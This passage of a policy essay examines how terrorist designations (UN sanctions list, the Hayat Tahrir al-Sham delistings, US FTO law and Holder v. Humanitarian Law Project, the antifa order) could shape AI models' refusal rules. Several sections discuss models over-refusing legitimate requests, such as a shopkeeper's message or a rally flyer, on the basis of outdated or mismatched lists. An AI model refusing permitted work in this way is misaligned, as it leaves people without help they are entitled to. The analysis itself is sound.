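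The OIC's delegate agreed that states need a precise definition, but insisted that it exclude the legitimate struggle of people under occupation, and named Palestine. Algeria's delegate recalled that others had once called Algeria's own liberation movement terrorist. Saul's definition partly meets this objection, since it exempts fighters who obey the laws of war, but not people under occupation who massacre civilians. If the OIC wants to protect only fighters who obey those laws, the disagreement is small. If it wants to protect the struggle regardless of method, no wording will settle the disagreement, because the exemption would then depend on the fighters' cause.

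Even if states had agreed on the definition, they would still have disagreed about which acts it covers. Fuhrer reports that Ukraine's delegate applied the elements of Saul's definition to Russia's conduct, and that Iran's delegate applied them to attacks on Iran, including the killing of its Supreme Leader. Saul said that some violence by Israeli settlers could qualify as terrorism. If a model's specification included this definition, users would make the same arguments, and the model would have to choose which account of an attack to rely on.

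Several non-governmental organisations made a more radical objection. They accepted that vague definitions help governments persecute people, but argued that better wording will not stop the persecution, because counter-terrorism law exists to bypass due process. They called for states to dismantle the whole security apparatus built after 2001. They have a point about governments that already ignore their own constitutions. A narrower definition can still help where independent courts enforce it, and a developer does not have a government's motive for jailing its opponents. But a developer could follow similar reasoning, drop its special rule on extremism and rely on a general ban on helping with violence, which would not require it to decide which causes are extreme.

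### How the Security Council's list works

The list began in 1999 with resolution 1267, which imposed sanctions on the Taliban. The Council later added al-Qaida, moved the Taliban to a separate list in 2011, and added ISIS to the original list's title in 2015. That list now covers a few hundred people, groups and businesses. States must freeze their assets, stop them from travelling and deny them weapons. The freeze covers all economic resources, including web hosting, so a government could argue that it also covers AI services.

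Any UN member can propose a name by submitting a statement of the case to a committee of all 15 Security Council members. The proposer must show that the person or group named is associated with ISIS or al-Qaida, for instance through fighting, financing or recruiting for either one or an offshoot. The committee decides by consensus, so any one member, permanent or elected, can block a name. A member can also put a proposal on hold for months before it has to object outright.

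Governments use this power to help their allies. Masood Azhar leads Jaish-e-Mohammed, a Pakistani militant group that the Council listed in 2001. India first tried to add Azhar in 2009, but China, an ally of Pakistan, held up or blocked the proposals until May 2019. Azhar stayed off the list for more than 17 years after his group was added. A model using the list during that time would have refused to raise money for Jaish-e-Mohammed but would have found no entry for its leader.

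Names can come off the list in several ways. A government can ask the committee to remove a name, and the committee must normally agree by consensus. But if the government that proposed the listing makes the request, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it. The Council can also remove a name by passing a resolution.

Listed people and groups can petition an independent Ombudsperson, whose office the Council created in 2009. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, speaks to the petitioner and makes a recommendation. A recommendation to delist takes effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or one of its members refers the case to the full Council, where permanent members have a veto. This appeal process is better than those for many national lists, and much better than anything available to a user whose request a model has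 declined.

The list is much narrower than its prominence suggests. It has included Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which later took power in Syria, because the group grew out of al-Qaida's Syrian branch. It has never included Hezbollah, Hamas, the Kurdistan Workers' Party or any neo-Nazi organisation, because none of them belongs to the ISIS or al-Qaida network. The Council set up a working group in resolution 1566 to consider measures against other terrorists, but its members could not agree on a wider list. A group's absence from the list therefore does not mean that the UN has examined and cleared it.

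### What a model would refuse under each text

If a developer copied the list into its rule, the model would refuse to write a fundraising appeal for ISIS, for al-Qaida's branch in Yemen or for Boko Haram in Nigeria. Few users would object, and the developer could point to a decision that binds every government. The model would write the appeal for Hezbollah's clinic, unless another rule or American law prevented it. The list also wouldn't stop the model from writing a recruitment leaflet for a neo-Nazi cell, so the developer would need a separate ban on recruiting for violence. Used alone, the list would make a model treat jihadist violence as extremist but not white supremacist violence. That is close to the stigma Saul wanted to avoid when he left out religion, and it would be hard to justify to a Muslim user.

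A developer that copied the list literally would also get a rule about money, weapons and travel. The sanctions don't forbid praising al-Qaida, so a developer that wants its model to refuse a poem in honour of Osama bin Laden has to add that restriction itself.

Under a rule based on Saul's definition, the model would refuse to help plan or recruit for a political bombing of civilians, whether the bomber belonged to ISIS, a neo-Nazi cell or no group. It could help the peaceful religious minority with its newsletter and environmental activists with a leaflet for a sit-in. Even a plan to smash a pipeline valve would fall outside the definition if nobody was likely to be hurt. The model should still refuse to help with that plan under a rule against helping with crimes, but it would have no reason to treat the user as a terrorist.

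The clinic appeal would normally pass, because raising money for medicine does not intentionally kill anyone. The model would not need to decide whether the clinic counts as an impartial humanitarian organisation, although that exclusion could matter if the developer added a ban on material support. A request for a poster recruiting Hezbollah fighters to attack Israeli soldiers would be harder. If the fighting were part of an armed conflict and the fighters obeyed the laws of war, Saul's definition would not class it as terrorism, and the model would have the same grounds for writing this poster as one for a national army. Most developers would not accept that result, and for American companies the law on material support probably forbids it. To avoid it, the developer would have to make the model refuse to write recruitment posters for any army, or go back to naming groups.

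## Hayat Tahrir al-Sham: a listed group that became a government

A rule that names groups needs updating when those groups change. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist armed group in Syria, was on the UN, US and British terrorist lists when it took Damascus in December 2024. Its leader became president within two months, but the last US listing did not end until August 2026. During that time, a model that copied these lists could have treated an ordinary request about the Syrian government as a request about terrorists.

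### From al-Qaida branch to government

HTS began in 2012 as the Nusra Front, al-Qaida's branch in Syria. The United States designated it that December, and the UN Security Council gave the group its own entry on the ISIS and al-Qaida list in May 2014. In July 2016 its leader, then known as Abu Mohammed al-Jawlani, renamed the group and said it no longer had ties to any outside organisation. The following January it became HTS, and Britain soon banned it under that name as an alias of al-Qaida.

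The UN did not accept that the group had broken with al-Qaida. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2026) reproduces a sanctions entry, last amended in November 2021, that still described the group as "aligned with Al-Qaida". As late as July 2024, UN monitors called HTS the predominant terrorist group in north-western Syria, according to UN News' *The de facto authority in Syria is a designated terrorist group* (2024).

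HTS launched its offensive on 27 November 2024 and entered Damascus on 8 December, ending Bashar al-Assad's rule. The UN sanctions on the group stayed in force. In late January 2025 al-Jawlani, now using his real name, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president. He ordered HTS and the country's other armed groups to dissolve, and many former HTS members took senior government posts.

### The delistings of 2025 and 2026

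The United States moved first, revoking the group's designation as a Foreign Terrorist Organization on 8 July 2025. In *Revoking The Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation Of Hay'at Tahrir Al-Sham*, Secretary of State Rubio (2025) cited President Trump's promise of sanctions relief, the announced dissolution of HTS and the new government's commitment to fight terrorism. However, a State Department spokesperson told the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw that HTS was still on a second American list, of Specially Designated Global Terrorists, as an alias of the Nusra Front.

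Britain lifted its ban on HTS in October 2025. The security minister, Jarvis (2025), told Parliament that officials had found the al-Qaida label "no longer accurate" and that lifting the ban served the national interest. He expected the change to help Britain work with Syria to fight ISIS, destroy chemical weapons and reduce irregular migration. The group stayed on Britain's separate sanctions list, which follows the UN's, until 2 March 2026. HTS likewise remained under UN-based sanctions in Canada after the country dropped it from its own terrorist list in December 2025 (Global Sanctions, *Canada removes Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham from terrorist entities list*, 2025).

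The UN took longer, partly because China was worried about Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army. *Delisting "Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham" and "al-Nusra" from UN Sanctions* (Abdulghany, 2026) reports that Washington proposed in June 2025 to remove al-Sharaa, his interior minister Anas Khattab and HTS together. After months of talks, diplomats separated the two men's case from the group's. The Security Council delisted the men on 6 November 2025 by 14 votes, with China abstaining. Its sanctions committee had updated al-Sharaa's terrorist entry three weeks earlier, when he was already president.

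On 27 February 2026 the committee removed the group itself, with no member objecting. The European Commission (2026) deleted the EU's matching entry on 9 March. The second American listing ended on 24 August. Rubio (2026) said in *Rescission of Syria's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism* that the changes removed the last major barriers to private investment in Syria.

By late 2026, HTS was off the UN, EU, British and American lists. Countries moved at different speeds, and Australia's February 2022 regulation listing the group was still in force in December 2025. Australian listings used to expire after three years, but OpenSanctions' *Australia's list of terrorist organisations* notes that they now continue indefinitely, so an old entry stays until someone removes it.

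These governments had evidence that HTS had changed. UN monitors had seen no "active links" with al-Qaida by mid-2025, and Syria had joined the coalition against ISIS. But ministers also said openly that they wanted investment, fewer migrants and a partner in Damascus. Taking power is not enough to get a group delisted, since the Taliban govern Afghanistan and remain under separate UN sanctions. A model that copies these lists will therefore classify groups partly according to governments' diplomatic interests.

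### Two posts from the offensive

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had both HTS and al-Sharaa on its own list of dangerous organisations and individuals during the offensive. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about content and can overrule them. Its ruling of 2 October 2025, *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict*, concerned two Facebook posts and examined what the listings meant for Syrians trying to follow the war.

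On 28 November 2024, a user who identified as a journalist posted the first, a video of an HTS commander, Abu Zubair al-Shami, announcing a new phase of the revolution. He urged his fighters to "attack your enemies and suffocate them" and told Assad's soldiers that they could only flee, defect or be killed. The user included the commander's name in the caption and added hashtags naming the offensive. Another user reported the video, and Meta removed it within 15 minutes of its posting, after it had received almost 5,000 views.

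The second post appeared on a public page on 7 December, the day before Damascus fell. It had no caption and showed a photograph of al-Sharaa with an extract from a speech he had given that day. In the extract, he told his fighters to leave captured cities to the police and "not waste a single bullet except in the chests of your enemy". Meta's automated systems flagged the post, and Meta removed it within minutes. Meta also penalised both users' accounts, blocking live broadcasts and making the pages harder to find.

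Meta's rule forbids "channelling" a listed group's official messages, which includes quoting them without a caption that condemns the group, discusses it neutrally or reports news about it. The Board agreed that both posts broke this rule and a separate rule against calls for violence. Even a brief neutral comment might have satisfied the channelling rule. Users were unlikely to know how to comply, because Meta does not publish its full list of banned groups. Its reviewers also worked from a longer, unpublished list of permitted topics, including ceasefires, humanitarian relief and local services.

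### The unpublished exemption for al-Sharaa

After al-Sharaa became president, Meta could not easily treat his speeches as terrorist propaganda. On 25 February 2025 it issued confidential guidance that let users share his official statements, speeches and interviews, but only those he gave as president. On 20 May it widened the exemption to cover any reference to him, including praise.

The exemption let users praise the president, but Meta continued to remove praise and support for HTS, the group he had led to power. No one else in the government had a similar exemption. Nobody outside Meta knew about the exemption until the Board announced that it was reviewing the case. The Board found that keeping the guidance secret failed to meet a basic requirement of human rights law, that people be able to find out what a rule allows.

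Meta was right to make an exception, since Syrians could hardly discuss their government without mentioning its president, al-Sharaa. But it did so through a private instruction about him alone. An AI developer could do the same in its unpublished guidance to annotators, and users would see only that the model had become more willing to discuss him.

### Why the Board split

A majority of the Board ordered Meta to restore both posts, even though they broke the rules. The majority relied on an allowance for newsworthy content, which it thought Meta should have extended to other people sharing the same video and image.

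The majority's main reason was that Syrians needed the information. Assad's government controlled the traditional media and arrested people for posting opposition news, so many civilians used social media to learn where the fighting was. The majority thought Syrians could learn from al-Sharaa's speech which way the rebels were heading, and could use the video's hashtags to find further reports. It did not hold the missing commentary against the users, because people in a crisis write quickly and those under surveillance have good reason not to explain themselves.

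The majority also thought the posts were unlikely to cause more violence. The commanders were instructing and encouraging their own fighters and had not called on civilians to join in. The people sharing the speeches also did not appear to speak for HTS.

A minority would have left both posts down because they were orders to kill, issued by senior leaders of a group with a record of serious abuses, and the leaders' followers were likely to obey. It saw little in either post that would help civilians stay safe, and believed people could find more objective updates elsewhere on social media. It also warned that letting ordinary users repost such orders without comment would in effect let listed groups back onto the platform.

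The two sides disagreed partly about facts. Al-Sharaa's words about captured cities and the advance on Damascus look more useful to a civilian than al-Shami's call to suffocate the enemy, but the Board had no figures on how much other information Syrians could reach. It asked Meta to study how the rule affects civilians in several conflicts. In its response, *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), Meta agreed to restore the posts but said it did not expect to carry out formal research. It offered to gather views from outside experts instead.

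### Violence against one side only

The Board also found that Meta's rules let users call for violence against a listed group but not against a regular army, however either side behaved. A supporter of Assad could write that HTS fighters deserved to die, but a supporter of HTS could not write the same about Assad's soldiers. Yet Assad's forces and their allies had killed the vast majority of the hundreds of thousands of Syrians who died in the war.

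The Board wanted Meta to have a way to correct such imbalances during a crisis, for example by suspending the ban on sharing a listed group's announcements, and to tell the public when it did so. Meta promised only to assess whether this was feasible.

A list-based rule could give a model the same bias. Suppose that in early December 2024 one user asks for a slogan urging Syrian soldiers to shoot HTS fighters, and another asks for a slogan urging HTS fighters to shoot soldiers. A model that refuses only to help listed groups would write the first slogan and decline the second. A model that follows a conduct-based rule against calls to kill would decline both. The list-based rule is also confusing to apply after the war, because many of the same fighters now serve in the state's army.

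### When a learned label outlives the listing

A model's information about armed groups comes mainly from its training data, and people use the model for months or years after those data end. A model whose data ended in October 2024 would describe HTS as a listed terrorist group that held part of north-western Syria. One whose data ended in September 2025 would describe al-Sharaa as a president still under UN sanctions. Both descriptions would have been accurate when the data ended but out of date by April 2026, when the UN listing had ended and one American listing remained.

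Newer data may not be enough to fix this. Official documents and news reports described the group as terrorist for more than a decade, and a model trained on them may still associate the group's name with terrorism. Web search can correct the model's description if it finds a recent page. It helps less if the model has learned to refuse anything connected with HTS, because the model may refuse before it searches. A classifier trained on old labelled examples could also block the answer.

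Relying on the UN list can also affect which requests a model refuses. Suppose an official at Syria's interior ministry had asked a model in October 2025 to write a police recruitment notice. The minister and the group he came from were each on the list, so a model applying it strictly would probably have refused. By March 2026 neither was listed, and the same model with an updated list could have written the notice.

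A model that is permissive about dealings with HTS can also rely on outdated information. From May 2025 an American licence let companies do business in Syria despite the role of HTS in its government. Companies no longer needed the licence once the United States delisted the group, so the United States cancelled it at the same time. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Rescinds Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* advises firms that relied on the licence to update their procedures, and warns that many individual Syrians remain under sanctions. A model that still recommends the licence would be giving out-of-date legal advice.

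A developer can reduce the problem by having the model date its claims. "The UN listed HTS in 2014" will stay true, even though "HTS is a designated terrorist organisation" became false in one country after another. OpenAI's approved answers about ISIS use the undated form, so they will stay accurate only as long as nobody delists ISIS.

### Civilians who need the announcements

The majority's argument about civilians applies to AI models too. Someone in Damascus on 7 December 2024 might have asked a model what al-Sharaa had just said and whether the road south was safe. A model that refused to repeat anything from a listed group would have withheld information the user needed, and the user might have had no time to argue with it.

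Plain information is also at risk of removal. Meta removed a comment that linked to the Wikipedia article on HTS, then restored it after the Board raised the case. Meta acknowledges in *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (2025) that the removal was an error.

A model has an advantage over a social network because it can supply missing context itself. Meta removed the posts partly because the users had not made clear why they were sharing the speeches. A model can name the speaker, give the date, explain that the claims come from one side in a war and leave out the calls to kill. That would meet much of the minority's concern about unfiltered orders. But the model might still misreport the speech, and a mistake about which road is safe could be worse than a refusal.

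### The abuses behind the listing

Many people would object that HTS deserved its label. The Board cites a 2024 UN report that found HTS members had tortured people and killed civilians without trial, acts that could amount to war crimes. According to the UN's old entry, the group also brought foreign al-Qaida operatives into Syria to carry out terrorist operations. On this view, a model was right to be cautious about HTS in 2024, and one that now describes it only as a former rebel movement would be hiding what the group did.

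The objection is a good reason to keep the history in the answer but a weaker reason to rely on the list, because the UN listed HTS for its links with al-Qaida, not for torture. The same UN investigators found continuing patterns of crimes against humanity by Assad's government, which killed far more people than HTS and was never on that list. A model that used the list to judge cruelty would have had a warning about HTS but not about Assad's government.

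Delisting HTS did not clear everyone who had been affiliated with it. On the day the United States removed the group from the last of its lists, it redesignated two former affiliates, one for supporting al-Qaida and the other for acting on behalf of the armed group Hurras al-Din. Britain has reserved the right to ban HTS again. A model trained to treat the group as cleared could therefore go out of date just as easily as one trained to treat it as terrorist.

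## The United States: terrorist designations and the case of antifa

American designations matter more to AI developers than any other country's, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American. These companies are already legally required not to serve listed groups, so copying the government's lists into a model's rules would be an easy next step. Both main lists require a foreign connection, which makes them narrower than American political rhetoric suggests.

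### How the Secretary of State lists a group

Congress created the list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTOs) in 1996. The Secretary of State decides who goes on it, in consultation with the Treasury Secretary and the Attorney General. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025), a group must meet three criteria:

- It is a foreign organisation.
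- It engages in terrorism or "terrorist activity", or retains the capability and intent to do so.
- It threatens the security of Americans, or the country's defence, foreign relations or economic interests.

A group can meet the second criterion by satisfying either of two definitions. The definition of terrorism requires "premeditated, politically motivated violence" against noncombatants. The definition of terrorist activity lists violent acts such as hijacking and assassination and sets few requirements about motive. A drug cartel that murders officials can therefore qualify without a political programme, whereas Saul's model definition would exclude it.

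The third criterion is so broad that nearly any armed group abroad could meet it. In 1999 the federal appeals court in Washington held that judges could not review a finding that a group meets this criterion, because it was a question of foreign policy.

The State Department's counterterrorism bureau assembles the evidence, some of it classified. The Secretary notifies congressional leaders seven days before publishing the designation, which takes effect on publication. The group then has 30 days to challenge it in the same appeals court. As PolicyRisk's *Title 8, §1189* explains, the court looks only at the government's record, and the government may show the judges classified material in private. The court can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or breaks the required procedure.

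The Secretary must review each listing at least every five years, and Congress can also revoke one. The Tamil Tigers were still among the 81 listed groups in September 2025, though Sri Lanka's army had destroyed them as a fighting force in 2009.

The second list, of Specially Designated Global Terrorists, comes from an executive order that President George W. Bush issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The State Department or the Treasury can add armed groups, people, companies and charities, including any that only supplied services to terrorists. The order's definition of terrorism includes acts dangerous to property or infrastructure if they appear intended to coerce civilians or a government.

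Americans may not do business with anyone on this second list, and the government freezes any of their assets it can reach. An FTO listing also makes it a crime to give the group material support, and it bars the group's foreign members from the country. Many groups are on both lists, but the government can choose which to use. *Treasury and State Department Designate Three Guatemalan Drug Trafficking Groups as Terrorists* (Nagle, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the government made one trafficking group, Los Lorenzanas, an FTO and put two others, Los Mendoza and Los Huistas, under global terrorist sanctions.

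### Material support and the Holder ruling

The material support law forbids anyone under American jurisdiction from knowingly giving a foreign terrorist organization almost any property or service. Its definition of material support, which the Supreme Court quoted in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), includes money, training, "expert advice or assistance", communications equipment and personnel. It exempts only medicine and religious materials. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if someone dies as a result. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the group was designated or engaged in terrorism, but not that the defendant wanted to help with violence.

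The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights organisation, wanted to help two listed groups use peaceful methods. The groups were the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting for a Kurdish state in Turkey, and the Tamil Tigers. The organisation's plans included teaching members to settle disputes through international law and to petition the United Nations, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Lower courts had found terms such as "training" and "service" unconstitutionally vague.

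The Supreme Court ruled for the government by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that even peaceful help could be dangerous because it frees a group's other resources for violence, gives the group legitimacy that helps it recruit and raise money, and strains relations with allies such as Turkey. He added that a group might use its knowledge of international law to stall negotiations while it rearmed.

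Under the ruling, people may still join a listed group, praise it and campaign for its cause, provided they act independently of it. It is a crime to support the group in coordination with it or under its direction. The majority did not say how much coordination makes support criminal, and it declined to suggest that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic organisations.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the government should have to show that a speaker knew or intended that the speech would assist terrorism. He objected that the argument about legitimacy has no natural stopping point, since independent praise also confers legitimacy. Cole (2013), who argued the case for the plaintiffs, saw the decision as a dramatic retreat from the Court's earlier protection of speech and association. Margulies (2011), in *Advising Terrorism*, took the government's concern more seriously and stressed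 the need to limit the "human capital" of listed groups. A trained negotiator is useful to an armed movement, whatever the trainer hoped. But Cole's objection is serious when a group wants to stop fighting. The PKK announced in May 2025 that it would disband, and the United States still listed it in August 2026, so an American who helped it draft disarmament proposals would be taking a legal risk.

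### What the ruling could mean for a model

Suppose a user tells a model that he is a PKK press officer and asks for a petition to the UN. This is very close to what the Humanitarian Law Project wanted to do. *Holder* suggests that an employee of an AI developer who wrote the petition, knowing who had asked for it, would be committing a crime. A journalist who asked the same model for an article in favour of delisting the PKK would be engaged in independent advocacy, which the ruling protects.

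Requests for advice are harder to classify. The statute defines training as teaching a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge. Explaining how UN human rights petitions work is probably teaching general knowledge, but coaching a PKK delegation through its own petition, with feedback on each draft, probably isn't.

It is also unclear whether a developer would have the knowledge the statute requires, since the model may be the only thing that has processed the press officer's message. Prosecutors could argue that the company knew because its system received the message, or that it deliberately avoided knowing. The company could reply that no human had read the message. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an ISIS attack merely by running services that ISIS also used. The ruling helps a developer that offers a general service,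 but it came in a civil suit under a different provision, and it concerned hosting posts, which is more passive than writing them.

Courts also have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI. *Holder* upheld the ban even for human speech, so winning protected status for model output would help a developer little unless the courts also narrowed that ruling.

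The sanctions list is stricter in one respect, because the Treasury can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know it was dealing with a listed party, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks*. The Constitution may limit sanctions too. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from punishing two American human rights advocates for advising the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who was under sanctions unrelated to terrorism. The judge found that the sanctions order probably restricted more speech than necessary.

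Given these risks, a cautious developer has good reason to make its model refuse work for anyone who claims to act for a listed group. That legal reason does not extend to essays about such groups, but an annotator who remembers only that "material support" is a crime could easily reject both. Anthropic's policy also uses that phrase.

### Nelson Mandela and the MEK

The African National Congress (ANC) led the struggle against apartheid in South Africa, and its armed wing carried out bombings, including one on Church Street in Pretoria that killed 19 people in 1983. A 1988 Pentagon report listed the ANC among the world's terrorist groups. The ANC was never on the FTO list, but American immigration law still treated its members as terrorists after the party won South Africa's first democratic election in 1994. Nelson Mandela, by then a Nobel Peace Prize winner who had become president, needed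 a waiver to visit the United States.

Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told senators in April 2008 that she was embarrassed to have to waive the rule for her South African counterpart. In July 2008, shortly before Mandela's ninetieth birthday, Congress passed and Bush signed a law that let officials exempt ANC members and required them to correct their databases. No one in government had seriously considered Mandela a threat for years, but the old entry had stayed because no one had made the effort to remove it.

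The Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian opposition group, killed Americans in Iran in the 1970s and later fought alongside Saddam Hussein's Iraq against Iran. The United States put it on the FTO list in October 1997 and removed it after a determined campaign. Britain removed the group from its own list in 2008 and the European Union did so in 2009, both after losing in court.

In Washington, the MEK's supporters organised rallies and conferences and paid former officials to speak at them. Those who called for its delisting included former New York mayor Rudy Giuliani, former Attorney General Michael Mukasey and former Vermont governor Howard Dean. The Treasury investigated some of the speaking fees in 2012. Under *Holder*, a speech coordinated with a listed group can be a crime, even if its only purpose is to get the group delisted. None of these men was prosecuted, but a Kurdish activist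 without such connections could not safely have counted on the same leniency.

The MEK also won in court. In 2010 the appeals court found that the State Department had not given it a fair chance to answer the unclassified evidence, and in June 2012 the judges ordered the department to decide within four months. The department delisted the group on 28 September 2012, citing its renunciation of violence, the lack of confirmed attacks for more than a decade, and its cooperation in closing its camp in Iraq.

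These reasons were respectable, so the money and famous speakers may not have been decisive, but they gave the MEK a hearing that few listed groups get. Designations can also change quickly with a new administration. The first Trump administration listed Yemen's Houthi movement on 19 January 2021, the Biden administration removed it four weeks later, and the second Trump administration restored it in March 2025.

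### Cartels and the Muslim Brotherhood

In February 2025 the administration put eight Latin American criminal groups on the list of foreign terrorist organizations, including the Sinaloa cartel and the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. Verza (2026), in *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America*, reported that 21 criminal groups in Latin America and the Caribbean were listed by September 2026, and counted 22 in November. The government wants to pressure these groups and anyone it thinks helps them. It justified listing the Guatemalan gangs by saying they used drug profits to finance violence and crime, as ABC News reported in *US declares three Guatemalan gangs to be terrorist groups, imposes sanctions* (2026).

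The cartels kill many people, and some control territory much as an insurgency does. Critics object mainly to the actions the label has made easier. Verza writes that the strategy served as a pretext for capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for dozens of attacks that killed more than 200 people on alleged drug boats.

Cartel designations create a problem for models that earlier listings seldom did, because cartels extort ordinary people. A shopkeeper in Michoacán might ask a model to write a polite message to the local cartel requesting a lower weekly charge. The message would arrange a payment to a listed group, but it may also keep the shopkeeper alive. A model that refused on the basis of terrorism law would treat a victim as a supporter.

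The Muslim Brotherhood is a different case because it is an Islamist movement whose national branches run charities and contest elections. In November 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider designating some branches as terrorist organizations. In January 2026 the State Department designated the Lebanese branch a foreign terrorist organization, and the Treasury put the Egyptian and Jordanian branches on the global terrorist list.

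The administration accused the Lebanese branch of joining rocket attacks on Israel and the other two of supporting Hamas. Egypt and Jordan had already banned the Brotherhood. Critics of a broad ban argue that its branches differ too much to be treated as one organisation. In Jordan's 2024 election the movement's political arm, the Islamic Action Front, won more seats than any other party. A model asked to write a campaign leaflet for one of the party's candidates would have to decide whether the American sanctions on the Brotherhood extend to the party.

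### The antifa order and NSPM-7

Antifa, short for "anti-fascist", is a loose movement of left-wing militants, some of whom use violence. On 22 September 2025, twelve days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed an order designating it a "domestic terrorist organization". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating Antifa as a Domestic Terrorist Organization* (2025), calls antifa a "militarist, anarchist enterprise" that seeks to overthrow the government. It accuses the movement of rioting, assaulting immigration officers and publishing opponents' personal details. Trump told agencies to use their existing powers against antifa's illegal operations and the people who fund them.

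No statute allows the president to designate a domestic group as a terrorist organisation. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Designating Antifa as Domestic Terrorist Group* notes that federal law provides a listing procedure only for foreign groups. Federal law defines domestic terrorism, which helps investigators, but joining or funding a domestic group on a presidential list is not a crime. The House Republican Policy Committee, which supported the order, described it as the first time a president had designated a domestic terrorist organisation. Its memo quoted congressional researchers who found that antifa appears to be decentralised, which makes it hard to say who belongs to it.

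The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order an attempt to designate an idea. That description fits antifascism, though some people who use the name commit violent crimes. Prosecutors can already charge them without a terrorist list. In October 2025, prosecutors in Texas used a separate material support law to bring terrorism charges over an armed attack on an immigration detention centre. That law forbids helping with particular violent crimes, whoever commits them, and resembles the conduct-based rule that a developer might write.

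Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). He cited Kirk's murder, the attempts on his own life and attacks on immigration officers as evidence of organised political violence. The memorandum directs the FBI's joint terrorism task forces to investigate such violence and its funders. It lists anti-American, anti-capitalist and anti-Christian views among the common threads in the violence. It also lets the Attorney General recommend further domestic groups for designation. In December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told the FBI to compile a list of groups.

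The Democracy Defenders Fund's *Standing Up for America's Civil Society and the Right to Peacefully Protest* (2026) argues that these documents turn federal law enforcement against political opponents, though it adds that strong legal protections remain. The memorandum's stated target is violence, but the views it mentions are lawful and widely held. A developer that used those views as warning signs would make its model flag socialists and atheists, among others, as possible extremists.

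### European groups and an Italian email provider

The administration could use the normal terrorist lists against antifa groups abroad. In November 2025 the State Department sanctioned four of them as global terrorists and said it would also list them as foreign terrorist organizations, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. designates four Antifa-linked groups as global terrorists and foreign terrorist organizations* (2025). One was Antifa Ost, which the department blamed for several attacks in Germany between 2018 and 2023 on people the group considered fascists. The others were an anarchist network based in Italy and two Greek groups.

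On 26 August 2026 the government sanctioned Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that provides encrypted email, mailing lists and blogs to left-wing activists. It also listed Palestine Action, which Britain had already banned, and Masar Badil, which the Treasury calls a front for a listed Palestinian group. The Treasury said the Italian collective vets its users for ideological agreement and knowingly serves violent groups, including the PKK. It did not accuse the collective of carrying out attacks.

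Mr. Sanctions' *August 26, 2026* (2026), a sanctions blog post, summarizes the government's fact sheet, which cites a German network that used the platform to claim responsibility for an attack on Berlin's power grid that killed one person and cut off 45,000 households. The collective also hosts about 10,000 blogs and 16,000 mailboxes. Sledge (2026), in *Trump Goes After Anonymous Email Provider in Italy*, found much less alarming users, such as an anarchist radio show in North Carolina and a Seattle book fair. The collective denies the allegations, and Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Sledge that the government was "going after the messenger".

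This case is relevant to AI developers because writing tools are also a digital service. An AI company that serves the general public is in a safer position than a collective that chooses its users by ideology. But the legal test for the collective was whether it had provided goods or services in support of terrorism, which a provider can do without taking part in violence. Developers may respond by refusing more than the law requires.

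The government's fact sheet also names an American group, Rose City Antifa of Portland, as a user of the collective's tools, The Jerusalem Post reports. Patel (2026), in *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists*, warns that false claims of such links could let the government use foreign terrorism powers against domestic opponents. The government has sanctioned an American organisation over foreign ties before. In 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, for supporting Hamas.

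The government says its focus on the left reflects the evidence. The State Department said in a fact sheet, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *State Department advances Trump crackdown on ‘far-left terrorism’* (2026), that far-left terrorists now account for more American plots and attacks than those of any other ideology. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, found in September 2025 that left-wing attacks were on course to outnumber far-right ones for the first time in 30 years. It also found that left-wing attacks had risen from very low levels and were far less deadly than right-wing or jihadist attacks. The figures support investigating left-wing violence but not treating it as the deadliest threat.

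### What a model would refuse worldwide

A model that followed both foreign lists would refuse the appeal for Hezbollah's clinic even to a Lebanese user who could legally raise the money at home. The exemption for medicine would not apply, because the appeal asks for cash. American courts have treated such fundraising strictly. In 2008 a jury convicted leaders of the Holy Land Foundation of supporting Hamas by sending money to charity committees in the Palestinian territories that were not themselves on the list.

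The model would also refuse to help a PKK negotiator with a peace proposal, a Michoacán shopkeeper with his message to the cartel, or an Italian writing a newsletter on behalf of Autistici/Inventati. If the developer copied only the FTO list, the model could write that newsletter and could also help the Jordanian Brotherhood advertise a food drive. American sanctions would still apply to the company in both cases, so leaving out the second list would not remove the legal risk.

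A model should accept a request from Ohio for a flyer advertising an antifascist rally, since the domestic antifa movement is on neither foreign list. It could still wrongly refuse, because many news stories say that the United States has designated antifa as a terrorist organisation, and a model trained on them may not distinguish a presidential order from a listing under the 1996 law. The developer would have to specify which decisions count.

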